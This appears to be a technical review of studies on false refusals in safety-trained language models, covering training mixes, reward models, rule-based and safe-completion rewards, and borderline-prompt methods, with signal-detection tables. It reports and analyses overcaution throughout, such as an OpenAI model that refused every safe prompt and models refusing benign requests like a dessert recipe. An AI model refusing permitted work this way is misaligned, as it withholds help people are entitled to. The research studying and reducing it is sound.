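For *Llama 2*, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples, so safety data made up at most a tenth of the total. The paper describes this as varying the data in the reinforcement learning stage, but Meta followed its supervised recipe, fine-tuning the pretrained model on each mix for two epochs. This is probably best read as a much larger version of the supervised experiments, with reward models scoring the outcome.

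As Meta increased the safety data, the average safety score rose and the most unsafe replies gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed constant, which Meta attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data. But people who talked to the models noticed that those trained on more safety data answered some questions more cautiously, so Meta trained a classifier to count false refusals.

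False refusals increased with more safety data on both sets of prompts that Meta tested. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate was only about 0.05% even with all the safety data. False refusals were far more common on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. More safety data also made the model respond more cautiously to a prompt about "sex in a pan", a dessert.

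An offset in the log-odds would produce this contrast, because most ordinary requests are apparently so far from the boundary that even a hundredfold rise in the prior odds would not change the reply. The constant helpfulness score is also unsurprising, since one extra refusal in 2,000 replies would hardly change an average.

### A reward model that favoured refusing everything

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes a more extreme failure at OpenAI. The safety training prompts included 2,679 that the model should answer, 2,679 it should firmly refuse, and 513 about self-harm that called for a gentler refusal. Annotators collected four replies to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The resulting comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The rest concerned helpfulness and included no unsafe requests.

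After reinforcement learning against this reward model, the language model had a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the test set.

Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the replies that annotators had collected for safe prompts. Annotators were instructed to collect varied replies but not told how often to include a refusal, and only a third of the safe prompts had one. Since there were as many prompts to refuse as to answer, the reward model's training data labelled refusals as good three times as often as bad. If each example counts once, a reward model that scored replies without using the request would score refusing higher than answering by ln 3, or about 1.1.

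The actual reward model's scores did depend on the request, but on safe prompts it gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. In the notation above, b was close to zero while a was large, so a model that refused everything would lose almost nothing on safe prompts and get the full reward on harmful ones. The small share of safety data didn't prevent this, probably because the other 99% of the comparisons contained few refusals from which the reward model could learn anything different.

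To fix this, Mu and colleagues replaced one of the worse replies to each safe prompt with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. This brought the ratio of good to bad refusals close to one to one, and the retrained model no longer refused everything. The fix is unusually informative about class balance because it changed only the replies, not the requests. A developer could split harmful and benign requests evenly, as OpenAI did, and still have a badly unbalanced set of comparisons.

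### Rule-based rewards

The main purpose of the study was to test a different source of reward. Mu and colleagues kept a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a score based on explicit rules:

R(total) = R(reward model) + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Most of the φᵢ are a grader model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the reply is true, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. The weights wᵢ depend on whether the prompt should be answered, firmly refused or gently refused. Saying that it can't comply therefore raises the model's reward on a request for malware and lowers it on a question about baseball.

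To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies of differing quality to each prompt and minimised

max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

averaged over pairs. This loss reaches zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. With so few weights, fitting takes minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. People labelled only 518 replies, which Mu and colleagues used to refine the grader's instructions.

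In a human evaluation, the model trained with rules answered 97.0% of safe prompts, and the model trained on the repaired human data answered 84.7%. The second model refused, for example, a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Mu and colleagues explain that the rules directly penalise every refusal of a safe prompt during training. A reward model trained on human comparisons has to learn the penalty from the bad refusals in its data. Even after the repair, many of those refusals came from a list of 50, and a language model can word a refusal in many other ways.

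However, evaluators found unsafe content in 2.7% of the replies from the rule-trained model and in none from the model trained on human data. Judging by the standard errors, these percentages cover all the prompts, most of which were benign. If all the unsafe replies were to prompts that called for a refusal, the rule-trained model gave unsafe replies to about one in seven of those prompts.

### Threshold or discriminability?

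The study's appendix gives both error rates for a smaller model at several stages of training. The two column headings appear to be swapped for most rows. With the headings as printed, the model trained on human data would refuse the fewest safe prompts, which contradicts the main results, and adding rules to its reward would not produce the 16-point drop in false refusals that the text reports. The table below reverses the headings and adds d' and c. It counts any reply without unsafe content as a hit, so H is somewhat inflated.

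| Training | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After supervised fine-tuning** | | | | |
| Helpfulness data only | 71.1% | 2.7% | 2.48 | +0.69 |
| With human safety data | 90.9% | 11.3% | 2.55 | −0.06 |
| With synthetic safety data | 89.7% | 10.0% | 2.55 | +0.01 |
| **After reinforcement learning** | | | | |
| Helpfulness reward only | 84.9% | 4.4% | 2.74 | +0.34 |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 24.7% | 3.14 | −0.89 |
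| Rules | 94.5% | 6.3% | 3.13 | −0.03 |
| Human safety data and rules | 96.2% | 8.3% | 3.16 | −0.19 |
| Human safety data cut to 518 replies | 94.9% | 28.5% | 2.20 | −0.53 |
| Rules, no safety data in supervised stage | 95.8% | 11.2% | 2.94 | −0.26 |
| Safety data in supervised stage, no rules | 89.2% | 4.4% | 2.94 | +0.23 |
| Rules, no reward model on safety prompts | 94.1% | 8.7% | 2.92 | −0.10 |

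Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on human safety data and the one trained on synthetic data for the rule-based method were nearly identical. Reinforcement learning raised d' to about 3.1 for both, but it lowered the first model's threshold, c, by 0.83 and left the second's almost unchanged. Automatic labelling gave the rule-based run slightly more prompts to answer than to refuse (2,855 against 2,537), but that should raise c by only about 0.04, so the difference must come mainly from the reward.

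Adding rules to the human-data reward moved the threshold most of the way back, again with almost no change in d'. With around 400 prompts of each kind, the standard error of d' is between 0.1 and 0.2, so a small difference in discriminability could go unnoticed, but the differences in c are much too large to be chance. The rules also cut false refusals by about ten points for a reward model trained on outdated safety data. (The table leaves that comparison out because its rows match the text only with the headings as printed.)

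Training on only 518 human-labelled replies instead lowered d' to 2.20, which supports Mu and colleagues' suggestion that there were too few comparisons to teach the model where the boundary lies.

Hand-set weights generally led to more false refusals than fitted ones. A set with large weights gave an H of 98.6% and an F of 12.3%, so the resulting model was almost as safe as the human-data model and had half as many false refusals.

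Training with smaller graders also made language models refuse more safe prompts, although it hardly changed their safety. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one in 32.7% of comparisons on prompts the model should answer, but in only 5.2% on prompts it should firmly refuse. With the largest grader, these rates were 1.5% and 0.3%. Errors concentrated on safe prompts reduce the average penalty for refusing them, which is another way of making b too small.

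### Changing only the prompts

Mu and colleagues also varied the ratio of prompts the model should firmly refuse to prompts it should answer, while keeping the reward fixed, and saw a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. This is closer to a direct test of the training mix than most supervised experiments, because a given reply to a given request received the same score in every run. However, they present the results only as a graph and don't say whether the models differed only in their refusal threshold.

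They separately varied the share of reinforcement learning prompts that were safety-related, which included both requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse. A larger share made the model safer and raised false refusals only slightly. This is a better tradeoff than would be expected from raising the proportion of refusals alone. The wording of refusals improved most.

Raising the number of self-harm prompts to match the number of prompts the model should answer improved gentle refusals without worsening the other safety measures. Adding prompts that call for some kind of refusal therefore doesn't always increase false refusals, at least when the reward distinguishes between kinds of refusal and there are still enough prompts the model should answer.

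### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI moved away from training models to choose between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI's short public account of the change, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, presents the new method as the next step after rule-based rewards. The technical report of the same title (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the earlier approach, using a question about the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the question was phrased technically, but refused when slightly different wording made a request for the same information sound more sinister.

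Safe-completion training scores the reply for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

r = h × s

A response with a severe violation has an s of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A milder violation reduces the reward. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative, so a bare refusal gets little reward even though it is safe. This removes most of the incentive that led the earlier OpenAI model to refuse everything.

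The formula still implies a threshold. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a well-explained refusal has 0.4. The refusal earns 0.4, so the full answer earns more only if its safety score is above 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. A partial answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety score of 1 earns more than the refusal, and more than the full answer if the full answer's safety score is below 0.67. The threshold depends heavily on the indirect-help score. If the best refusal scored only 0.05, a full answer would earn more with a safety score as low as 0.06.

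Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained with this method and the other with refusal training. Both had the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when the prompt was clearly benign or malicious. Its safe replies to malicious prompts also scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. That scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, so much of this gain may come from more helpful refusals rather than fewer refusals.

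Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking's safety improvement over o3 was larger, at nine percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and ten on malicious ones, but those two models also differ in many other ways. When replies to prompts about biological risks were unsafe, graders judged the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of cases for GPT-5 Thinking and 42.7% for o3.

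These results suggest that the model chooses better replies, but they don't show whether its refusal threshold moved, because Yuan and colleagues didn't report H and F. They also held the mix fixed, so its effect under the new reward is unknown. In principle the mix could still matter, because the model has to predict how the graders will judge a reply to an unclear request.

Some refusals are also intentional. Under the new policy, the model should politely refuse a user who states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the requested information would otherwise be allowed. For other requests, the model chooses between a direct answer, a restricted answer and a refusal that offers alternatives, so there are now two boundaries instead of one. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question declines to give the details, then lists safety standards and other ways it can help. For a professional planning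 a display, that is arguably still a false refusal, but whether it is counted as one depends on how the evaluator scores partial replies. OpenAI's later models also still refuse some benign requests, as GPT-5.6 sol's results on FalseReject show.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to keep the model's decision to refuse unchanged and alter only what follows, so that the user receives an explanation and constructive alternatives. In principle, this method could make refusals more useful without changing H or F.

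### When a prompt gives no signal

Recent work on refusals often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If all the replies earn the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing to that step of training. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies this problem on difficult harmful prompts, where the model may never produce a safe reply to reinforce.

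It also means that the nominal mix can be misleading. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, and the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers 300 of the harmful ones but only 30 of the benign ones. Half of all the prompts are harmful, but ten in eleven of those that provide a signal about when to refuse are harmful. If the model starts to refuse more of the benign prompts, they provide a signal again and, with a suitable reward, push it back towards answering. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of replies lacks this feedback.

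Researchers differ on how much benign data this kind of training needs. *CHASE* (2026) treats benign examples as unnecessary during GRPO but critical in the supervised stage that follows. It describes the supervised data as half harmful and half benign, but it also lists three equal parts, two of refusals and one of helpful answers, which would make two thirds of the data refusals. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* is more cautious about leaving out benign prompts, warning that training a model to suppress harmful replies can also make it refuse benign requests unnecessarily. It uses separate objectives to reward safety on harmful prompts and usefulness on benign ones.

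## Benign requests that resemble harmful ones

The harmful share of a training mix doesn't depend on which benign requests make up the rest. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful requests with refusals, 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful replies, and 100 borderline benign requests, also with helpful replies. Raising the number of borderline requests to 1,000 only lowers the harmful share of the whole set from 4.7% to 4.5%. But among the requests that look harmful, the share with refusals drops from 91% to 50%. If the model can't yet tell these requests apart, its probability of refusing one of them should also drop from about 91% to about 50%.

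Borderline benign examples change the kinds of request in the benign class, so they can alter the likelihood ratio as well as the prior odds. They may make the model refuse less often whenever a request looks harmful, or they may teach it to distinguish the two classes better. Only the second effect reduces false refusals without letting through more harmful requests.

### How training on one request changes another

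In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked refusals during fine-tuning. Following Bianchi and colleagues, they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful and borderline prompts rose together. By the end of training, the two larger models replied safely to over 90% of harmful prompts, but all three models refused more than 20% of borderline ones.

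To explain this, they used an approximation for how one training step affects the model's predictions elsewhere. If the model trains on request x with reply y, the log-probabilities of the possible first tokens of its reply to another request x′ change by about

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores for each token. For a refusal example, the step raises the score of a word such as "Sorry" and lowers the others. K measures how much a change in the scores for x also changes those for x′, and it is large when the same weights strongly affect both. A converts the change in scores into a change in log-probabilities. If K is large for a harmful request and a borderline one, teaching the model to refuse the first also makes it more likely to refuse the second.

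Lu and colleagues estimated the size of K for 25 harmful, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary prompts. K was particularly large between harmful and borderline prompts and stayed fairly stable throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore taught the model to refuse without weakening the link that spreads refusals to borderline prompts.

In the early and middle stages of training, Qwen2.5 1.5B's refusal probability also reached about 10% on a request to describe how a hurricane forms, and its average over 300 ordinary prompts rose sharply. Some rise is expected from the base rate, because 4.8% of the training examples were refusals and the model hadn't yet learned to recognise harm. Training on the helpful examples presumably lowers the refusal probability again later.

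The 10% is the sum of the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases, not a refusal rate. A model that always picks the most probable token would still describe the hurricane. Some of the phrases also overlap, so a reply that begins "I'm not able to provide you with" is counted twice, because "I'm not able" is also on the list.

It is less clear why 20,000 helpful examples don't protect borderline prompts from refusal. K was larger between borderline and ordinary prompts than among ordinary prompts, so the helpful examples should have had some influence. One likely reason is that helpful replies open in many different ways, so training on them raises the scores of many different words, while training on refusals keeps raising the scores of the same few. The size of K also doesn't show the direction of the influence, so a large K doesn't necessarily make an answer more likely.

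### Harmful examples push in the same few directions

Chen and colleagues measured how much refusal examples reinforce one another. For each of 200 harmful prompts paired with a refusal, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's trainable weights. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of these gradients. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the top ten directions accounted for 78% of the gradients' total squared length, compared with 29% for benign prompts paired with helpful replies.

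Part of this concentration comes from the refusals. When Chen and colleagues paired the benign prompts with the same set of refusals, the share was 57%. The remaining gap suggests that harmful prompts have something in common beyond the wording of their replies. The gap persisted after the researchers subtracted each group's average gradient.

For a borderline request x, the refusal margin introduced earlier is

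m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(answer | x)

Let ḡ be the average gradient of the harmful examples, and let g(refuse) and g(answer) be the gradients for teaching the model to refuse or answer x. Let P be the projection onto the few dominant directions of the harmful gradients, and I the identity matrix. Chen and colleagues split the effect of a harmful update on the margin into a part inside those directions and a part outside them:

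A = ⟨P[g(refuse) − g(answer)], Pḡ⟩

R = ⟨(I − P)[g(refuse) − g(answer)], (I − P)ḡ⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. They state in Proposition 1 that if A > |R|, a sufficiently small step on the harmful examples raises the margin by η(A + R), plus terms of order η². This condition means that the pull towards refusing inside the dominant directions outweighs the total effect outside them.

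The condition is stricter than necessary, since to first order the margin rises whenever A + R is positive. Even so, it held for 70% to 84% of held-out borderline prompts across three models and five stages of training. The formula was worse at predicting which prompts would change most, with a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.37 between predicted and actual changes.

The proposition covers only a training step on harmful examples alone. When the mix also included borderline examples and helpful replies, the average margin on held-out borderline prompts fell during training, from 0.215 to −0.093 for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

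### A mix with borderline examples

The training set behind those figures had 500 examples: 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary instructions, and 100 borderline prompts, half of them from OR-Bench-Hard. Chen and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning on this set with their method, GOAL.

GOAL removes the part of each borderline example's gradient that lies along the ten dominant harmful directions. Although the borderline examples teach the model to answer, that part of the step would have raised the probability of refusing more than the probability of answering for 70% to 76% of held-out borderline prompts. Removing ten random directions instead left the model with more false refusals than plain fine-tuning did. GOAL also adds a contrastive loss, which pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts.

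In the table, H is the share of safe replies to 516 harmful prompts, and d' and c use the false refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard.

| Model and training | H | F, OR-Bench-Hard | d' | c | F, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat**, before | 99.8% | 73.5% | 2.26 | −1.76 | 24.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 97.9% | 34.0% | 2.44 | −0.81 | 7.7% |
| GOAL | 98.6% | 23.0% | 2.95 | −0.74 | 3.0% |
| **Gemma-7B-it**, before | 97.5% | 37.8% | 2.27 | −0.82 | 36.0% |
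| Plain fine-tuning | 97.7% | 41.9% | 2.20 | −0.89 | 25.3% |
| GOAL | 98.8% | 29.9% | 2.80 | −0.87 | 12.7% |

Plain fine-tuning raised Llama's compliance on OR-Bench-Hard from 26% to 66%, and GOAL raised it to 77%. On the 516 harmful prompts tested, most of the gain from plain fine-tuning looks like the result of a looser threshold. The original model's d' implies that loosening its threshold to reach the same false refusal rate would have produced about 17 harmful replies, and the fine-tuned model gave 11. The original model gave only one, so its d' is uncertain.

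The results on JailbreakBench are more favourable. Llama replied safely to 96 of the benchmark's 100 harmful prompts at all three stages, which would put d' at 1.12 before training and 2.16 after plain fine-tuning. If only the threshold had shifted, H should have fallen to about 76%. Fine-tuning therefore probably improved the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, unless the model never treats the other four prompts as harmful, in which case H would be a poor measure of the threshold. With only 100 prompts, the test could also miss a two-point rise in harmful replies like the one on the larger set.

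The further gain from GOAL is easier to interpret. Both error rates fell relative to plain fine-tuning, and c hardly moved, so discrimination improved.

A shift in a single refusal threshold doesn't explain Gemma's results. Plain fine-tuning made it refuse fewer prompts from OKTest, XSTest and CoCoNot but more from OR-Bench-Hard, even though OR-Bench-Hard supplied half of the borderline training prompts. Training must have changed how the model ranks requests by harmfulness.

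None of the training prompts came from OKTest or CoCoNot, and false refusals fell on both sets for both models. For Llama, the rate on CoCoNot dropped from 28.0% to 11.9% with plain fine-tuning and to 9.8% with GOAL. The newer Qwen3-8B had less room to improve because it already answered 84.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and neither method raised that share by more than two points.

Chen and colleagues also reduced the weight of the harmful examples in plain fine-tuning of Llama. Halving that weight gives the loss the same balance as cutting the harmful share of the mix from 40% to 25%.

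| Weight on harmful examples | H | F, OR-Bench-Hard | d' | c | F, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.9% | 34.0% | 2.44 | −0.81 | 7.7% |
| 0.75 | 93.6% | 32.4% | 1.98 | −0.53 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 87.8% | 31.4% | 1.65 | −0.34 | 3.3% |

The refusal threshold rose, as the base-rate argument predicts, but harmful replies increased from 11 to 63 out of 516 while false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by less than three points. The harmful examples were evidently teaching the model which requests to refuse as well as how often, and the model lost some of what they taught.

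### Adding answers or separating representations

Every fine-tuned model in those experiments saw the 100 borderline prompts, so the results don't show what the prompts contributed. Lu and colleagues compared training with and without such prompts, adding XSTest's 250 safe prompts, with helpful replies, to their mix of 21,000 examples. In another version, they used the same 250 prompts without replies in a short contrastive stage before the usual fine-tuning. This stage, which they call DCR, trains the model to represent harmful and borderline prompts differently at a middle layer, so that later refusal training spreads less from one to the other.

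The table gives results for the two larger models, with d' and c again based on OR-Bench-Hard. H is the share of replies that a safety classifier judged safe, while F comes from a search for refusal phrases. Because H and F are measured differently, comparisons between rows are more reliable than the absolute values.

| Model and training | H | F, OR-Bench-Hard | d' | c | F, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
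| **Qwen2.5 7B**, no borderline prompts | 95% | 66% | 1.23 | −1.03 | 13% |
| Borderline prompts with answers | 95% | 47% | 1.72 | −0.78 | 15% |
| DCR | 94% | 29% | 2.11 | −0.50 | 6% |
| **Llama 3 8B**, no borderline prompts | 93% | 41% | 1.70 | −0.62 | 11% |
| Borderline prompts with answers | 91% | 41% | 1.57 | −0.56 | 13% |
| DCR | 91% | 15% | 2.38 | −0.15 | 8% |

Adding the answered prompts greatly raised Qwen's compliance on OR-Bench-Hard but did not raise Llama's. Across the three models and the four test sets other than XSTest, compliance rose in six of 12 comparisons, stayed the same in three and fell in three. Even on XSTest, whose prompts the models had just trained on, compliance rose by only two to eight points. The effect may have been limited because the 250 answered prompts made up barely 1% of the mix, which had four times as many harmful prompts.

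DCR reduced false refusals on all four other test sets for all three models, with little or no loss of safety. On OR-Bench-Hard, it raised d' by 0.7 to 0.9. However, Llama's accuracy on two sets of science questions fell by five or six points. DCR's first stage also used 500 extra harmful prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the data was used. Still, the results suggest that how a model trains on borderline prompts can matter as much as whether the mix contains them.

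### Matched pairs

Pairing each harmful request with a benign one on the same subject shows a model more directly where the boundary lies. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried this for a policy of refusing political manipulation and targeted persuasion but answering factual questions about politics.

Qwen3-8B was first trained on refusals alone. Its refusal rate on the political requests it was meant to decline rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. Its average rate of unsafe replies on three general harmfulness tests, which cover much more than politics, fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But training on this one narrow kind of harm also raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble harmful ones, from 2% to 74%.

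A generator made the pairs by rewriting each harmful training prompt twice, once as another harmful request and once as a benign request on the same topic. Training taught the model to refuse the harmful version and kept its predictions on the benign version close to those of the original model. Adding this data cut refusals of benign requests in 1,539 held-out pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusals of the harmful requests also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

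These rates correspond to a rise in d' from 1.84 to 2.89 and in c from −0.48 to +0.29, so the pairs loosened the threshold and improved discrimination. Unequal spreads probably do not explain the change in d'. A threshold shift alone could account for both results only if the line relating z(H) to z(F) had a slope of 0.18, well below the 0.48 and 0.62 found earlier in the jailbreak experiments.

The held-out pairs came from a separate collection of prompts but were made by the same procedure and cover the same topic, so they are a fairly easy test of generalisation. López-Ávila and colleagues also built about 12,000 benign prompts that sound dangerous, in 18 types. Training on these mainly reduced false refusals of dangerous-sounding prompts, whereas training on the pairs mainly reduced false refusals of the benign prompts in other pairs. The datasets were not perfectly matched, but the pattern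 suggests that each kind of benign example mostly reduces false refusals of requests that resemble it.

### Jailbreak-shaped benign prompts

In the mixed training runs by Gupta and colleagues, adding benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks raised Llama 3 8B's computed d' by 0.6 to 0.9 on test prompts from the same collection as the training data, although unequal spreads could account for much of the increase.

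WildGuardMix, a different collection, shows a smaller gain in discrimination.

| Llama 3 8B, tested on WildGuardMix | H | F, borderline benign | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96.8% | 20.2% | 2.69 | −0.51 |
| Harmful only, hardest | 99.7% | 80.4% | 1.89 | −1.80 |
| Mixed 1:1, hardest | 97.1% | 51.2% | 1.87 | −0.96 |
| Harmful only, random | 99.1% | 74.3% | 1.71 | −1.51 |
| Mixed 1:1, random | 95.6% | 39.8% | 1.96 | −0.72 |

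Here the benign prompts moved the threshold by about 0.8 in both cases, but d' rose by only 0.25 with randomly chosen harmful prompts and not at all with the hardest ones. The values for the harmful-only runs depend on very few harmful replies, so small differences in d' mean little. Much less of what the model learned about telling real jailbreaks from imitations carried over to prompts from elsewhere.

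Gupta and colleagues argue that ordinary benign examples would not have worked as well, because most over-refusal occurs on other kinds of requests. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that a small matched set of benign examples did more than a much larger ordinary one. But their experiments don't test it, because they trained on ordinary benign prompts only by themselves, never mixed with the harmful ones.

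### Choosing prompts near the boundary

If borderline prompts help because they lie close to the boundary, the closest ones should help most. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called RASS to find them. RASS computes the direction in a model's internal representations that leads from harmful prompts to benign ones that several models refuse, then selects the candidate prompts furthest along it. The method was good at finding difficult prompts. Llama 2 7B refused 6% of the English candidates and 61% of a test set assembled from those selected for several models.

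Training on such prompts achieved much less. Pan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Llama 2's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 76.5% to 75.1% with randomly chosen borderline prompts and to 73.8% with selected ones. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 52.3% to 50.8% and 49.5%, respectively. Each model refused about 17 fewer prompts out of 1,300 with selected training prompts than with random ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

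The main comparison includes no corresponding refusal rates for harmful prompts, so it can't show whether the models got better or worse at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. If that ability didn't change, Llama 2's improvement amounts to a threshold shift of less than 0.1 standard deviations. A prompt evidently needs more than closeness to the boundary to be effective in training.

### Teaching a cautious answer

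The replies to borderline prompts in the training data also affect false refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues found that replacing another source's helpful replies with the model's own cut false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. FalseReject's training set instead pairs about 15,000 borderline prompts with structured replies. Each reply distinguishes the safe and unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe one, explains the concern about the other, and ends with a note of caution.

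Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general instructions from the public Tulu 3 dataset and fine-tuned pretrained models on the combined data. They scored replies with their Useful Safety Rate, which counts careful partial answers as successes throughout. The table gives the rates of failure, meaning unsafe replies on SORRY-Bench and direct refusals on the two benign sets.

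| Model and fine-tuning data | Harmful, SORRY-Bench | Benign, FalseReject-Test | Benign, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 7B**, Tulu 3 only | 8.2% | 34.5% | 46.7% |
| With FalseReject | 5.3% | 0.8% | 22.5% |
| **Llama 3 8B**, Tulu 3 only | 5.3% | 42.6% | 55.4% |
| With FalseReject | 4.4% | 1.2% | 35.3% |

The training almost eliminated direct refusals on FalseReject's own test set. It also reduced them on OR-Bench-Hard, which was not used in training, but about half of Qwen's and nearly two thirds of Llama's remained.

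Both kinds of failure declined, but a second experiment shows that, with this measure, such a decline isn't good evidence of better discrimination. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 12,000 reasoning examples, after which only 38.3% of its replies to StrongREJECT's harmful prompts were safe. Adding 1,300 FalseReject examples with written reasoning raised the share of safe replies to 100%, even though every request in FalseReject is benign. The model also scored 100% on OR-Bench-Hard. It may have learned to recognise harm from these benign examples, since their replies discuss unsafe readings of the requests at length. Or it may simply have learned to answer every sensitive request in the same careful, partial way.

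## Wording and stock replies that become refusal cues

A phrase that has nothing to do with harm can predict refusal in the training data. If harmful requests in a safety dataset often start with the same few words, a model can learn to refuse any request that starts with them. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but doesn't determine it. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the intent behind a request from superficial features such as the word "exploit", which is common in safety datasets but also appears in ordinary questions from programmers. Stock wording in the replies can strengthen these shortcuts.

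### A phrase with its own class ratio

Suppose that 40% of the harmful training requests and 2% of the benign ones open with "Walk me through". By Bayes' rule, this opening multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 0.40/0.02 = 20, whatever the user goes on to ask. In a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests, 400 harmful and 20 benign ones would open this way, so 95% of the requests with this opening would be paired with refusals. If only 10% of the requests in the set were harmful, the figure would still be 69%.

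If the phrase is unrelated to the other evidence of harm, it works like a change in the prior odds only for requests that contain it. For a model with a d' of 2.5, the phrase lowers the refusal threshold for those requests by (ln 20)/2.5, or 1.2 standard deviations. After training on the balanced set, the model would refuse 48% of benign requests that open with the phrase and 7% of those that don't.

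On new requests from the same writers, the shortcut raises the hit rate from 89% to 91% and lowers the false refusal rate from 11% to 8%. But if 20% of real users open with the phrase, whether or not they mean harm, the hit rate is 88% and the false refusal rate is 16%, both worse than without the shortcut. A test set from the same source as the training data would not reveal this problem.

Adding 380 benign requests that open with the phrase would put it in 400 refused and 400 answered requests. Adding 380 benign requests without it would lower the harmful share of the whole set by the same amount, but 95% of requests with the phrase would still be paired with refusals.

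A model may also learn a simple cue before it learns to judge intent. Liu and colleagues suggest that once the cue predicts most of the correct replies, the remaining error is too small to teach the model much about intent, a problem known as gradient starvation. In one of their reinforcement learning runs, false refusals kept rising between about steps 40 and 100 even though the reward was already near its maximum. They support this explanation with a heuristic analysis of a simplified model, which doesn't establish that full language models behave the same way.

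### Refusal triggers in harmful requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* examines the harmless content of harmful training requests. The researchers asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each request and rewrite the request without the harmful intent. For example, a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents became a request for the steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o refused the rewritten request, they repeated the extraction. They call the results refusal triggers.

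They then had GPT-4o rephrase each trigger at three increasing distances from the original. The table shows how often two models refused these harmless requests before and after training on refusals and ordinary helpful examples. The Llama 3 model is a version others had modified to remove its refusals.

| Request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
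| Trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Rewording the requests had almost no effect on refusals as long as the content stayed the same, so the models had not simply memorised strings of words. Dropping details made refusals less common. For Llama 2, part of this decline did not come from the new training, because the original model already refused the vaguer requests less often. But the increase in refusals caused by training also shrank, from 45 points for the triggers to 29 for the most distant requests.

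The study also compared the model's internal representations of the triggers with those of everyday requests from Koala, a collection of dialogues. It measured the cosine similarity between representations at the last token of each request, averaged over layers 15 and above. The requests that a fine-tuned Llama 2 refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were to theirs. This is weaker evidence that the triggers cause refusals, because by the last token a model's later layers may already reflect the reply it is about to give. This model refused 95% of the triggers, so any other request it was about to refuse might resemble them for that reason alone.

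Changing the benign data is a better test. The table below shows the results of the earlier comparison between 248 trigger-matched examples and about 22,000 from Alpaca. H and F come from JailbreakBench, and the last two columns give false refusals of everyday requests and school mathematics problems.

| Model and benign data | H | F | d' | c | F, Koala | F, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3**, before training | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | +1.06 | 5.0% | 0.0% |
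| Alpaca | 100% | 96% | 0.83* | −2.16* | 57.2% | 95.8% |
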